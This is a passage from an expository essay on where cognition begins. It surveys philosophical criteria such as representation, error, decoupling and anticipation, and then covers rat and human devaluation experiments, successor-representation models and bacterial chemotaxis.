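The philosopher Fred Dretske raised a further problem using some ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. Tiny internal magnets align them with the earth's magnetic field, which guides them down to sediment without oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. Whether the bacteria have misrepresented where the safe water is depends on the function of their magnets. They have if the function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is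 to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, since the experimenter changed the field itself. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found safe water by following the field.

Dretske's answer was to require learning. An animal that can learn any number of new signs of the same thing has a state that no fixed list of signs can define, so the state must stand for the thing itself. This would exclude the bacteria, which have one sign and can't acquire another. It would also seem to exclude inborn perception, which is a serious drawback, since an animal's eyes can presumably mislead it before it has learned anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later appeared to drop the requirement for content in general, but he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

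In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) describes a more demanding kind of error, in which the failure must register within the system's own organisation, not just with an outside observer. Wu offers this as one mark of the kind of representation that can support inference, and allows that other states may also count as representations. Heater B falls short because nothing in it registers the error caused by the lamp. A second thermometer might help if a disagreement between the two made the heater discount one of them. But this would be a modest addition to a thermostat, which suggests that even Wu's kind of error isn't enough on its own to make a system cognitive.

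Jerry Fodor proposed a different criterion in his 1986 essay *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, responds to stimuli such as light. A sensor can respond directly to the intensity of light because that property figures in laws of nature. Being a crumpled shirt is not such a property, so no sensor can detect it directly, and a person who recognises a crumpled shirt has to infer what it is from other properties. Fodor argued that responding to properties that figure in no law of nature requires mental representation.

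His distinction is clear, and it excludes the thermostat as well as the paramecium. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which properties figure in laws. Light intensity and crumpled shirts are easy to classify. A simple circuit that responds only to things that are small, dark and moving is harder to classify, because each property is easy to sense but the combination matters only to certain animals.

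### Decoupling

In his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny used the term "decoupled representation" for an internal state that tracks some feature of the world without being tied to a particular behaviour. Suppose an animal registers where a rival is. If this only ever makes it flee, the state is little more than a trigger. If the animal can use the same information to flee, take another route or steal the rival's food, the state is decoupled from any one response. It is also decoupled from the stimulus if the animal can still use it when the rival is out of sight.

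In the doctoral dissertation *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, Djedovic (2020) argues that cognition begins with a related ability to take the world to be a certain way, whether or not it is that way. He starts from the opportunities for action that an organism's surroundings offer. A squirrel that could drink, stuff its cheeks with acorns or preen itself has only three options, but it may combine them, put them in order or make one depend on another. Djedovic counts 34 possibilities even in this simplified case.

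Every organism has to narrow down its possible actions, and for simple organisms the surroundings can largely determine which one they take. A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient because the gradient is there. A student who wants an education, by contrast, might read the textbook, review her notes or talk to the instructor, and the best choice depends on facts she may be unable to check. She reads the textbook because she believes it is a concise account of the subject.

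Djedovic makes the difference precise by comparing two forms of explanation. In both, an agent X does Y to reach a goal Z:

- For the bacterium, Y helps to bring about Z, given the actual state of the world.
- For the student, X takes the world to be in state S, and Y would help to bring about Z if the world were in S.

The student can therefore fail in two ways. She may act reasonably on a false assumption, as when the textbook turns out to be rambling. Or she may believe that the textbook is the best choice and review her notes anyway, failing to act on her own reasons. She may also do both, or succeed by luck. The bacterium can fail only by acting in a way that doesn't match its surroundings.

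One could object that we could describe the bacterium in the same terms. We could say that it takes the water ahead to be richer in sugar, and that if an experimenter has laid a false trail, it has acted reasonably on a false assumption. Djedovic partly concedes this. He writes that all explanation by goals presupposes that the system takes the world to be a certain way, and that explanation by reasons only makes this explicit. But he replies that making it explicit is unnecessary for a bacterium, which can find out the state of its surroundings with almost no effort, so the gradient alone explains what it does.

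This reply makes the border depend partly on which explanation is more convenient. The second kind of failure gives a more objective basis for the distinction. If an organism can hold an assumption and still not act on it, the assumption and the action must be separate states, and that is a fact about the organism. Sterelny's version has the same advantage, because an experimenter can find out how many responses use one internal state. Neither version gives a sharp line. A state may be available for two responses or two hundred, and Djedovic says his two forms of explanation are the ends of a spectrum.

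### Looking ahead

Anticipation, which Ferber emphasised, can be a matter of degree. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) grades goal-directedness by how far a system's generative model extends in time. A generative model assigns probabilities to the hidden causes of what the system senses and to the sensations those causes would produce. For example, a model of a cup of tea might link the tea's temperature, which nobody can see, to how a sip would feel.

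Their proposal uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes living things as keeping their sensations close to what their models predict. The basic quantity is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation. With natural logarithms, a sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Free energy adds a second term:

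free energy = surprise + error in the estimate of hidden causes

The second term measures how far the system's current estimate is from the best estimate the model and the observation allow. It is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. A system can lower its free energy by improving its estimate or by acting to change what it senses. For example, an animal that is too warm can infer that the day is hot or move into the shade.

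Some systems assess future observations as well as present ones, by working out what each available action would probably lead to. Beni and Friston call the quantity that guides the choice of action expected free energy, which they describe as the expected cost of an action minus the information the system expects to gain from it. Someone with a hot cup of tea might take a careful sip, which risks a scalded tongue but also shows whether the tea needs cold milk. The choice depends on outcomes that may never happen, including the scald from drinking at once.

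A cup of tea cools without predicting anything. How fast it cools depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. Beni and Friston group the weather and biological evolution with the cup. They also argue that single cells lack advanced agency, while humans and other animals that anticipate the consequences of their actions have it.

They still call the cup's cooling goal-directed in a basic sense and say that one can model it with negative feedback. This uses "feedback" loosely, since the cup, like Mayr's cooling iron bar, isn't a control system.

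Because free-energy descriptions apply so widely, the whole proposal faces a serious objection. If a modeller can describe a cup of tea as lowering its free energy, the fact that a similar description fits an animal doesn't show that the animal contains a generative model. The model may exist only in the modeller's equations. Aware of this risk, Beni and Friston write that sophisticated systems "look as if" they evaluate the consequences of different choices, and they warn against reading every feature of such a model as a literal description of the system.

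In their defence, a good model of the cup needs only its present state, whereas a good model of the tea drinker has to include her expectations about actions she hasn't taken. If leaving those expectations out makes predictions of her behaviour worse, that is some evidence that they help produce it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a rule of thumb can produce behaviour that looks planned, as *Portia* shows. Beni and Friston also compare their examples only verbally and don't calculate the depth of any organism's model.

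The proposal combines a scale with a threshold. A system's model can predict a second or ten years ahead, with no natural cutoff in between, but it either includes the system's own possible actions as causes of what the system will sense or it doesn't. A device that extrapolates a target's path predicts the future but may not cross this threshold. A database with a detailed map isn't cognitive by this standard if it doesn't model the effects of its own actions, however little the map depends on present stimuli.

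### Neural activity that maintains its own patterns

Barandiaran and Moreno, in *On What Makes Certain Dynamical Systems Cognitive*, try to define cognition without assuming that it requires representations. They also reject any definition by behaviour, because a system can imitate behaviour without having whatever normally produces it. For example, someone can copy another person's movements, or even their speech, without understanding either.

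They look for the answer in how a system is organised and, like Bich, trace a living thing's goals to the way it maintains itself. But they argue that staying alive isn't enough for cognition. An animal in perfect health can fail at a cognitive task, and the opposite of cognition is something like coma, madness or a loss of coherence in behaviour, rather than death or illness. So cognition must have its own standards in addition to those of metabolism.

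The nervous system makes this possible. Metabolism builds and feeds it but doesn't determine its moment-to-moment activity. What a group of neurons will do next is easier to predict from the activity of other neurons than from that of the kidneys. Barandiaran and Moreno call this independence of neural activity from metabolism "decoupling", whereas Sterelny's decoupling concerns stimuli and responses.

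Particular patterns of neural activity support particular ways of sensing and moving. A pattern survives only if the behaviour it produces keeps having the results that sustain the pattern. At first, the parts of the nervous system that regulate the body strengthen or weaken patterns according to their effects on the body. As connections between patterns multiply, the patterns come to depend more on each other than on those bodily effects. On Barandiaran and Moreno's definition, cognition appears when preserving this network of patterns becomes the main regulator of neural activity.

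Barandiaran and Moreno illustrate this with a dog named Coggy. Coggy is usually friendly to strangers and especially to his owner, Phil, but one day Phil comes home smelling different and Coggy barks at him. Barandiaran and Moreno find it hard to explain the bark by evolution, metabolic need or learning. They think the bark comes from a breakdown in Coggy's habitual way of recognising Phil. An engineer could evolve a robot that behaves as Coggy does, reacting whenever a familiar object has an unfamiliar smell, but the robot might have no web of habits for the smell to disturb.

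The example is weaker than Barandiaran and Moreno suggest. Barking at a familiar figure with the wrong smell could be a useful alarm, which evolution or learning might well have produced. A larger problem is that nobody can yet check the definition against a brain. Barandiaran and Moreno acknowledge that no empirical research exists on the overall organisation of brain activity at the scale they need. They offer a hypothesis and suggest studying it first in simulated robots that evolve to keep an internal variable stable through their own behaviour.

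Their requirement excludes thermostats and any robot that merely imitates cognitive behaviour. It probably also excludes the simplest nervous systems, which they think work mainly under inborn constraints. Neurons aren't necessary, since anything that plays the same role inside a self-maintaining system would do. They say the nervous system's independence develops gradually, so a growing animal doesn't become cognitive at a single moment.

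### A frog and a pellet

Suppose an experimenter moves a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what the frog's visual signal represents in cases like this, and so about whether the frog has made a mistake.

For Ruth Millikan, what the frog's signal means depends on how the frog uses it. The signal goes to the system that catches prey, whose function is to provide food. That system fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with something edible. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place, and the frog is wrong when it snaps at a pellet.

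Karen Neander argues that the signal's meaning depends on what can cause it. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, but it cannot respond to their nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. On her account, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. This is true of the pellet, so the frog has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. Frogs can still misrepresent things, however. One with damage to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs.

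Neander's account fits the science of vision better, because researchers usually explain how an animal detects an object's surface features before they ask what value the object has for the animal. Millikan's account explains more directly why frogs have the signal at all. Both accounts allow the signal to be wrong, even though the frog's strike is reactive. The capacity for error can therefore appear below the teleonomic level as well as above it, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to mark where cognition begins. Wu's stricter kind of error would require the failure to leave a trace in the frog itself. If the frog spat out the pellet and then ignored others like it, that would be a good sign of such a trace.

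A direct connection from the visual signal to the tongue would explain the frog's snap, so there is no need to assume a represented goal. The signal occurs when a suitable object is in view and produces one kind of response, so it shows little or no decoupling. The frog also does not need to compare the results of snapping with those of waiting. It is impossible to tell from a snap whether the frog's neural activity maintains a web of patterns.

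| Requirement | Does the snap meet it? | Sharp line or degrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Represented goal | No need to assume one | Degrees, with clear cases at both ends |
| Capacity for error | Yes, though Millikan and Neander disagree about the pellet | Sharp in principle, but its place depends on the theory of content |
| Error that the system registers | Only if the failure changes something in the frog | Sharp in principle |
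| Decoupling | No | Degrees |
| Looking ahead | No sign of it | A threshold, then degrees |
| Self-maintaining neural patterns | Unknown | Degrees |

These verdicts apply to the frog's snap, not to the whole frog. If the frog waited beside the spot where a pellet had disappeared, the state guiding its waiting would be at least partly decoupled from the stimulus.

The clearest conflict is between Millikan's account of error and the organisation that Barandiaran and Moreno require. For Millikan, the frog's ancestry sets the standard of correctness. Barandiaran and Moreno reply that a history of selection can't give a system a purpose unless that history affects how the system works now. If someone bred cars for their colour, for example, no car would then have the purpose of pleasing its owner.

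The two views disagree about an exact copy of the frog that has no ancestors. For Millikan, the copy's visual signal would have no function yet, so it couldn't be wrong about the pellet. Barandiaran and Moreno would apply the same standards to the copy as to the original, because both have the same organisation. Millikan's view accounts better for broken parts, because history explains why a gland that can no longer secrete its hormone still has the function of secreting it.

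The requirements also conflict over machines. A machine that had explicit goals, used them in many ways and chose its actions by predicting their results would meet every requirement concerned with representation. It would still fail Barandiaran and Moreno's requirement if it did nothing to maintain itself, because their web of patterns has to be part of a self-maintaining system.

The three-level scheme separates cognitive from teleonomic systems by decoupling, since it requires cognitive systems to have representations that work in the absence of what they represent. Heater B is teleonomic because its target has an effect only when compared with the present reading. The student with her textbook is clearly cognitive, whether or not her plans extend beyond the afternoon. Animals and machines with a few partly decoupled states fall between the two. For these, saying which state is decoupled,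 and from which stimuli and responses, is more informative than insisting on a single label.

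## Experiments that test for the cognitive level

A rat that presses a lever for food looks much the same whether it expects the food or presses out of habit. To tell which, animal psychologists change something, such as the value of the food, while the rat is away from the lever, and then watch what it does when it returns. If the change affects its pressing before it has learned anything new from pressing, the rat must have combined what it learned about the change with something it already knew about the results of pressing.

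### Making the reward worthless

The standard test for the cognitive level is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then used lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill, to give the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recount that the rats ate less of a food after it had been paired with the illness several times.

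Finally, the rats returned to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing no longer produced food. Rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

The control rats had also been ill and developed an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't account for the difference. No food arrived during the extinction test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing the lever now led to food they disliked. The first experiment presented the two foods on separate days, and the second alternated them within each session, with the same result.

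An older theory held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. If that were all the rats had learned, spoiling the food afterwards would not have weakened the link.

### Two choosers at two levers

The test distinguishes model-free from model-based choosers. Suppose lever L gives a pellet worth 1.0 and lever R gives sucrose worth 0.8. A model-free chooser stores one number for each lever, learned from the results of past presses, while a model-based chooser stores which outcome each lever produces and calculates that outcome's current value.

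Both choose by a softmax rule, which favours the better lever but sometimes picks the other. The slope of the rule sets how strongly it favours the better one. With a slope of 5, the probability of pressing L is

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (value of L − value of R)))

After training, both choosers value L at 1.0 and R at 0.8. The difference is 0.2, and 5 × 0.2 = 1, so each picks L with probability P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368 = 0.73. Their behavior during training does not distinguish them.

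The experimenter now makes the pellet worthless while neither chooser has access to the levers. The model-free chooser hasn't pressed L since, so its stored value for L is still 1.0, the difference is still 0.2, and P(L) is still 0.73. The model-based chooser values L by its outcome, a pellet now worth 0, so its difference is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Multiplying by −5 gives 4, so P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^4) = 1 / 55.6, or about 0.02.

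If pellets arrived during the test, the contrast would soon disappear. Suppose the model-free chooser moves its stored value a tenth of the way towards each new result. Three worthless pellets would take L from 1.0 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, which is below the value for sucrose. Withholding all food prevents this. Unrewarded presses still lower the stored values, whether or not anyone has spoiled the pellet, which is another reason to have a control group.

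A less decisive animal is harder to classify. With a slope of 1, the same values give 0.55 for the model-free chooser and 0.31 for the model-based one, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small experiment.

### Overtraining in rats

In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, as in the earlier experiments, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Bouton (2021) writes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the animal continues to press even though it would reject the pellet if offered it.

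Overtraining does not always produce a habit, although *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the overtraining effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. Bouton and his colleagues rewarded presses only while a 30-second tone was on, and their rats still passed the devaluation test after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. Rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewards.

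The predictability of the reward seems to explain this. In the original procedure, only about half of the tones brought any food. When Bouton's group made every tone bring at least one reward, while keeping the total number of rewards the same, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the result is certain.

The type of cue also affects habit formation. Bouton's rats formed habits even with uncertain rewards when the cue was the lever sliding into the box. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* used the same cue with 13 rats, which were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive.

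Dickinson had proposed instead that a habit forms when a well-trained animal presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any link between how much it presses and how much it earns. This predicts that habits should form slowly on ratio schedules, where reward depends on the number of presses, because pressing faster always earns more. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that sensitivity to devaluation appeared to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats working for alcohol on a ratio schedule were still sensitive to devaluation as a group after at least 100 sessions, although some animals became more sensitive and others less.

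In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions but responded to it after 16. Insensitivity to devaluation can therefore come before sensitivity, so it is not always caused by long practice.

### Overtraining in people

The evidence from humans is weaker. In a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were sick of it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits by overtraining, some of them attempts to repeat this experiment. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) tested people across several laboratories and also found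 no effect of training duration. A later study by Gera's group found none either.

Pool and colleagues noticed that most participants in both groups had hardly changed their pressing, and suggested that the task creates habits within a single day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a more ordinary explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. A participant who still wants the snack, or plans to eat it later, has a good reason to keep pressing.

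One experiment used gold bars and diamonds on a screen as rewards instead of snacks. Both were worth money at first, but the students were then told that one would now cost them money. Of the 107 students, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups sharply cut their presses for the costly item, with no significant difference between them. When the students were clustered by how far they adjusted, 40 of the 52 who trained for three days fell in the more responsive cluster, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one. If one day had been enough to create strong habits, most people should have kept pressing for the costly item.

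Participants' pressing changed less when the devaluation had been less effective, judging by their ratings of the two items. The correlation was 0.32, and a reanalysis of the two earlier snack studies gave 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest and the analyses were not preregistered, so ineffective devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. Announcing a loss may also prompt people to think, a concern that *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises about instructed devaluation in general.

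Tests under time pressure give different results. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they responded within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone at two and a half to three seconds. So people do seem to form habits in the laboratory, but they can override them given a little time, which a slow-paced devaluation test allows.

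### Learning a maze without a reward

Latent learning experiments introduce a reward where there was none before. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food every day.

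A single meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze. In the simplest kind of model-free learning, each choice point takes its value from the next one, so the first meal would raise the value of only the last choice, the second meal would raise the value of the choice before it, and so on for about two weeks. Faster methods credit every turn made on the rewarded run, so they would also give some credit to the wrong turns.

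The rats had apparently learned the layout during ten days when they had little reason to use it. This is good evidence that their knowledge was decoupled from their response, because it had little effect on their route until there was food to find. However, the unfed rats also improved slightly. Being lifted out of the maze at the end may have been a small reward, so some of the learning may not have been latent.

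### A stored map of what comes next

Passing either test might seem to show that an animal thinks through its options step by step, as a model-based chooser does. There is a cheaper way to pass. A system can store, for each situation, how often it expects to visit every later situation, counting distant visits for less. This is the successor representation, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula for turning it into values. In words:

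value of a situation = the sum, over all later situations, of expected visits × reward there

The system stores its predicted visits separately from the rewards, so, as *Reward Bases* points out, it can recompute every value at once if the rewards change. It learns the visits from experience, adjusting its predictions for a situation each time it passes through it.

If L now opens a left-hand room containing pellets and R opens a right-hand room containing sucrose, the stored prediction for L, ignoring the discount for distance, is one visit to pellets and none to sucrose. The prediction for R is the reverse. The value of L is 1 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.0. Once the pellet is worthless, this value falls to 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0 and the system presses L with probability 0.02, so it passes the devaluation test without simulating anything.

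In the next test, the pellet has its original value again, but the route to it changes. The experimenter puts the rat directly into each room, where it finds that the foods have swapped places. The rat's predictions for the rooms change, but because it hasn't started from a lever, it still predicts that L leads to a pellet and keeps pressing L with probability 0.73. A model-based chooser works out that L leads to the left-hand room, which now has sucrose worth 0.8, and that R leads to the right-hand room, which now has a pellet worth 1.0. The difference is −0.2, which gives P(L) = 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27.

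| Probability of pressing L | Model-free | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pellet made worthless | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Foods swapped between rooms | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested people for this pattern in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such a task. Participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence leading to a different reward. They then see the sequences only from the second stimulus onward. In one condition, the two rewards are now swapped. In the other, the third stimuli are swapped, and each keeps its old reward. Finally, participants choose between the two starting stimuli, which they haven't seen since the change. Either swap should reverse their preference, because the start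 that used to lead to the larger reward now leads to the smaller one.

In two studies, people adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped sequences. A purely model-free chooser should fail to adjust to either change, while an ideal model-based one should adjust to both. The difference suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions. They may well combine these with some step-by-step planning, since doing worse with swapped sequences doesn't mean they failed to adjust. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues' description of the pattern as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

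Latent learning doesn't rule out the successor representation either. A rat could form its predictions while exploring a maze without food, then combine them with the food's value as soon as it found some. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning along these lines.

A system with a successor representation still belongs at the cognitive level by the criterion of decoupling, though less securely than a planner. It can use its expectation of a pellet when no pellet is present, and it can combine that expectation with any new value. But it can't build a new route from parts it learned separately. The swap test also depends on how the animal divides up its world. If a rat values the left-hand room rather than the food in it, swapping the foods changes a reward, and a system with a successor representation passes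 after all.

### Reading a pass and a fail

Passing the devaluation test is evidence that an animal's behaviour depends on some internal state about the outcome and on the outcome's current value. It doesn't show that the animal plans, and the internal state may not even be about the action.

Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Eight rats became ill straight after a session with the sugar water. The other eight became ill only after a delay, which doesn't produce an aversion. In the extinction test, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action no less, although the sugar water depended on both. Balleine and colleagues attribute the drop to Pavlovian learning, in which cues close to the food lose their attraction.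 A change in an action further from the food is therefore better evidence that the animal is using what it knows about the action's result.

In a second experiment, the first action did decline if the rats had tasted the sugar water again between the illness and the test. Until then, they apparently hadn't learned that they now disliked it, so a rat can fail the test even if it understands what the action produces. Anyone who reports a habit needs to show that the devaluation worked on that animal and that the animal had a chance to discover its new dislike before the test.

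Even a genuine habit is specific to one action in one setting. In another experiment that Bouton reviews, rats with a well-established habit ate an unexpected meal of different pellets for half an hour just before the test. They then pressed less for the devalued food, but rats that hadn't had the meal did not. Bouton and his colleagues also trained rats briefly in one box and at length in another, and devalued the food in both. The same rats then pressed less in the first box but kept pressing out of habit in the second.

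The rats must have kept their knowledge of what the lever produced, since none of these treatments retaught it. So a habit in one task doesn't show that an animal lacks the cognitive level. To show that it does, a researcher would need failures across many tasks and settings, after both short and long training, with evidence that the devaluation worked.

### Habit as a change of level

*Agency* (2024) describes the switch in nearly the same terms as the three-level scheme. It represents action as nested control systems, in which higher systems set the goals of lower ones. Learned actions "descend to closed teleonomic systems" when they become habitual, and a change in emotional state or an unpredicted change in the context can raise them again. Bouton's results with surprise meals and different boxes fit this last claim well.

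The first half is less certain. Bouton describes a habit as a link between a situation and a response, and if the situation simply triggers a fixed movement, the habit is reactive. Devaluation can't settle whether it does, because it shows only that the food's value no longer influences the pressing. The disturbance test could, if an experimenter stiffened the lever for a rat with an established habit. If the rat made its usual movement and left the lever up, the pressing would be reactive. If it pushed harder until the lever went down, it would be correcting towards an end state, and the pressing would be teleonomic with respect to the lever's position, even though the rat would refuse to eat the pellet it earned.

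## Whether bacteria are teleonomic or cognitive

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nervous system, but it swims towards food by comparing present conditions with recent ones. Some authors consider this only a feedback loop, while others call it a simple form of cognition. They largely agree about the chemistry, so most of their disagreement must be about something else.

### How the bacterium finds food

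An *E. coli* cell swims by turning five to ten flagella, long filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments bundle together and push the cell forward in a run. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell tumbles, then runs in a random new direction. The cell can't steer, but it delays the next tumble when conditions are improving. This behaviour, called chemotaxis, gradually moves it towards food and away from toxins.

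Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe the parts that connect the receptors to the motors. They write as though an attractant, such as a nutrient, started the chain of signals. In the standard account, which the steps below follow, an attractant damps it:

1. Five types of receptor in the cell's membrane respond to different conditions, including amino acids, sugars and oxygen. An attractant binds to the outer part of a receptor and changes the receptor's shape.
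2. The change makes CheA, an enzyme at the receptor's inner end, less active. CheA supplies phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY that carries phosphate binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. When there is less of it, tumbles become rarer and the run continues.
4. Meanwhile, the enzyme CheR steadily attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to the receptors. These make CheA more active. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, and works faster when CheA is active. While an attractant holds CheA back, the tags therefore build up until CheA is about as active as it was before.

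The fourth step is slower than the others, so it works as a short memory. Binding depends on the concentration now, while the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration a few seconds ago. If the two match, the cell tumbles at its usual rate, however rich or poor the water is. This lets the system work across five orders of magnitude of concentration.

Berg (1988) explains why a simpler method, comparing the concentration at the front of the cell with that at the back, would fail. A swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so every direction would seem to be an improvement.

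Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time. They moved *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, suddenly from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so there was no gradient between the front and back of each cell after the change. The cells still tumbled after a drop in concentration and swam unusually smoothly after a rise.

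### A memory of about four seconds

Researchers time the response by tethering a cell by one flagellum, so that the motor turns the whole cell body and an observer can see the direction of rotation. Segall (1985) used this method in the doctoral thesis *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli* and found that cells responded on average 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after an attractant or repellent was added.

The cell's memory lasts about four seconds. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, gave tethered cells pulses, steps and waves of stimulation and worked out how much each past moment affected the motor. Stimulation in the most recent second counted positively and stimulation in the three seconds before it negatively, and the cell responded to the difference.

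A simplified version, which weights all moments within each period equally, shows what this achieves:

signal = average concentration over the last second − average over the three seconds before it

Suppose a cell is swimming up a gradient. The concentration around it rises by 1 unit per second and has just reached 100. The average over the last second is 99.5 and the average over the three seconds before that is 97.5, so the signal is +2. If the cell were swimming down the same gradient, the signal would be −2. In still, uniform water, the signal is 0 whether the concentration is 100 or 1,000.

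If the concentration jumps from 100 to 110 and stays there, as in Macnab and Koshland's experiment, the signal one second later is 110 − 100 = 10. After two seconds, the earlier period contains one second at 110 and two at 100, so its average is 103.3 and the signal falls to 6.7. After three seconds the signal is 3.3, and after four it is 0. The cell has adapted, and its signal is now the same as that of a cell that has always lived at 110.

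Experiments on mutants provide strong evidence that methylation stores the cell's record of past concentrations. Segall and colleagues found that cells unable to add or remove methyl groups weighted the concentration over the last second as normal cells do, but did not compare it with earlier concentrations. After a small step in concentration, these mutants failed to adapt over periods of up to 12 seconds.

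Four seconds may be a compromise between moving up a gradient quickly at first and gathering where there is most attractant in the long run. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior* models both. A response that is ideal for one is poor for the other, but when the model takes both into account, its best response closely matches the curve that Segall and colleagues measured. The match shows that a fixed, inherited response could work well without any learning, though it doesn't prove that natural selection made this trade-off.

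### The case for "teleonomic"

Chemotaxis is a closed loop, because swimming changes the concentration at the receptors and the receptors change the swimming. If a current carries the cell into poorer water, the cell tumbles sooner, which changes its direction. The loop's end state is the best water the cell can reach, rather than a target concentration comparable to a thermostat's target temperature. Inside the cell, the methyl groups form a second loop, which returns CheA to its usual activity after each change.

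By the criterion of decoupling, chemotaxis is teleonomic. The methyl groups arguably represent something absent, since the water they reflect is now behind the cell. But they affect behavior only through a comparison with what the receptors are currently binding, and that comparison controls only how often the cell tumbles. Like a thermostat's target, the methyl groups can't serve any other purpose.

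Bogdan draws a line here based on the kind of goal an organism has. *Grounds for Cognition* reserves "teleonomic guidance" for organisms whose goals are diffuse and usually close by, and whose behaviour is simple and indiscriminate. Such guidance relies almost entirely on laws of nature and a cooperative environment. *E. coli* fits this description well. It never has to identify a food source, because diffusion spreads the food into a gradient and climbing the gradient usually leads to more food.

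Bogdan thinks guidance becomes more demanding when an organism has to pick out a particular distant goal using the traces it leaves on the senses. A frog looking for flies has this problem, but *E. coli* doesn't. At a still higher level, organisms model situations in their minds and create new goals through desires and plans. Bogdan uses "cognition" for whatever processing guides an organism to its goals, so he applies the word even at the teleonomic level and would not say that bacteria lack cognition.

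In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) treats the chemotaxis system as a finite state automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. This description is useful, but it doesn't exclude cognition, because any computer with a finite memory is a finite state automaton, including one that plans routes.

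A better argument comes from Farnsworth's count of the levels at which an organism controls itself. An organism scores 1 if information inside it helps determine what it does next, and 2 if it also created some of that information, for example by learning a new target. *E. coli* scores 1, because it inherited both its goal and the rules by which it responds. Its memory of the last few seconds is "ephemeral" and does not change those rules. To score 2, a bacterium would have to adjust the settings of its chemotaxis system to serve a higher goal, and Farnsworth knows of none that does.

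Even so, Farnsworth's support for the teleonomic view is uncertain. He calls the link between sensing and acting in bacteria a basic form of cognition, but his conclusion says the first cognitive systems appeared much later, when neurons and muscle cells evolved. The number of levels he distinguishes is the same either way.

### The case for "cognitive"

Bechtel and Bich follow Pamela Lyon, who distinguishes two ways of studying cognition. Researchers who take the anthropogenic approach start from human abilities and investigate which other creatures share them. Those who take the biogenic approach start from what any organism has to do to maintain and reproduce itself, and treat cognition as part of how it does this. The biogenic approach lets researchers study the basic elements of an ability in a bacterium, which has far fewer parts to trace than a brain.

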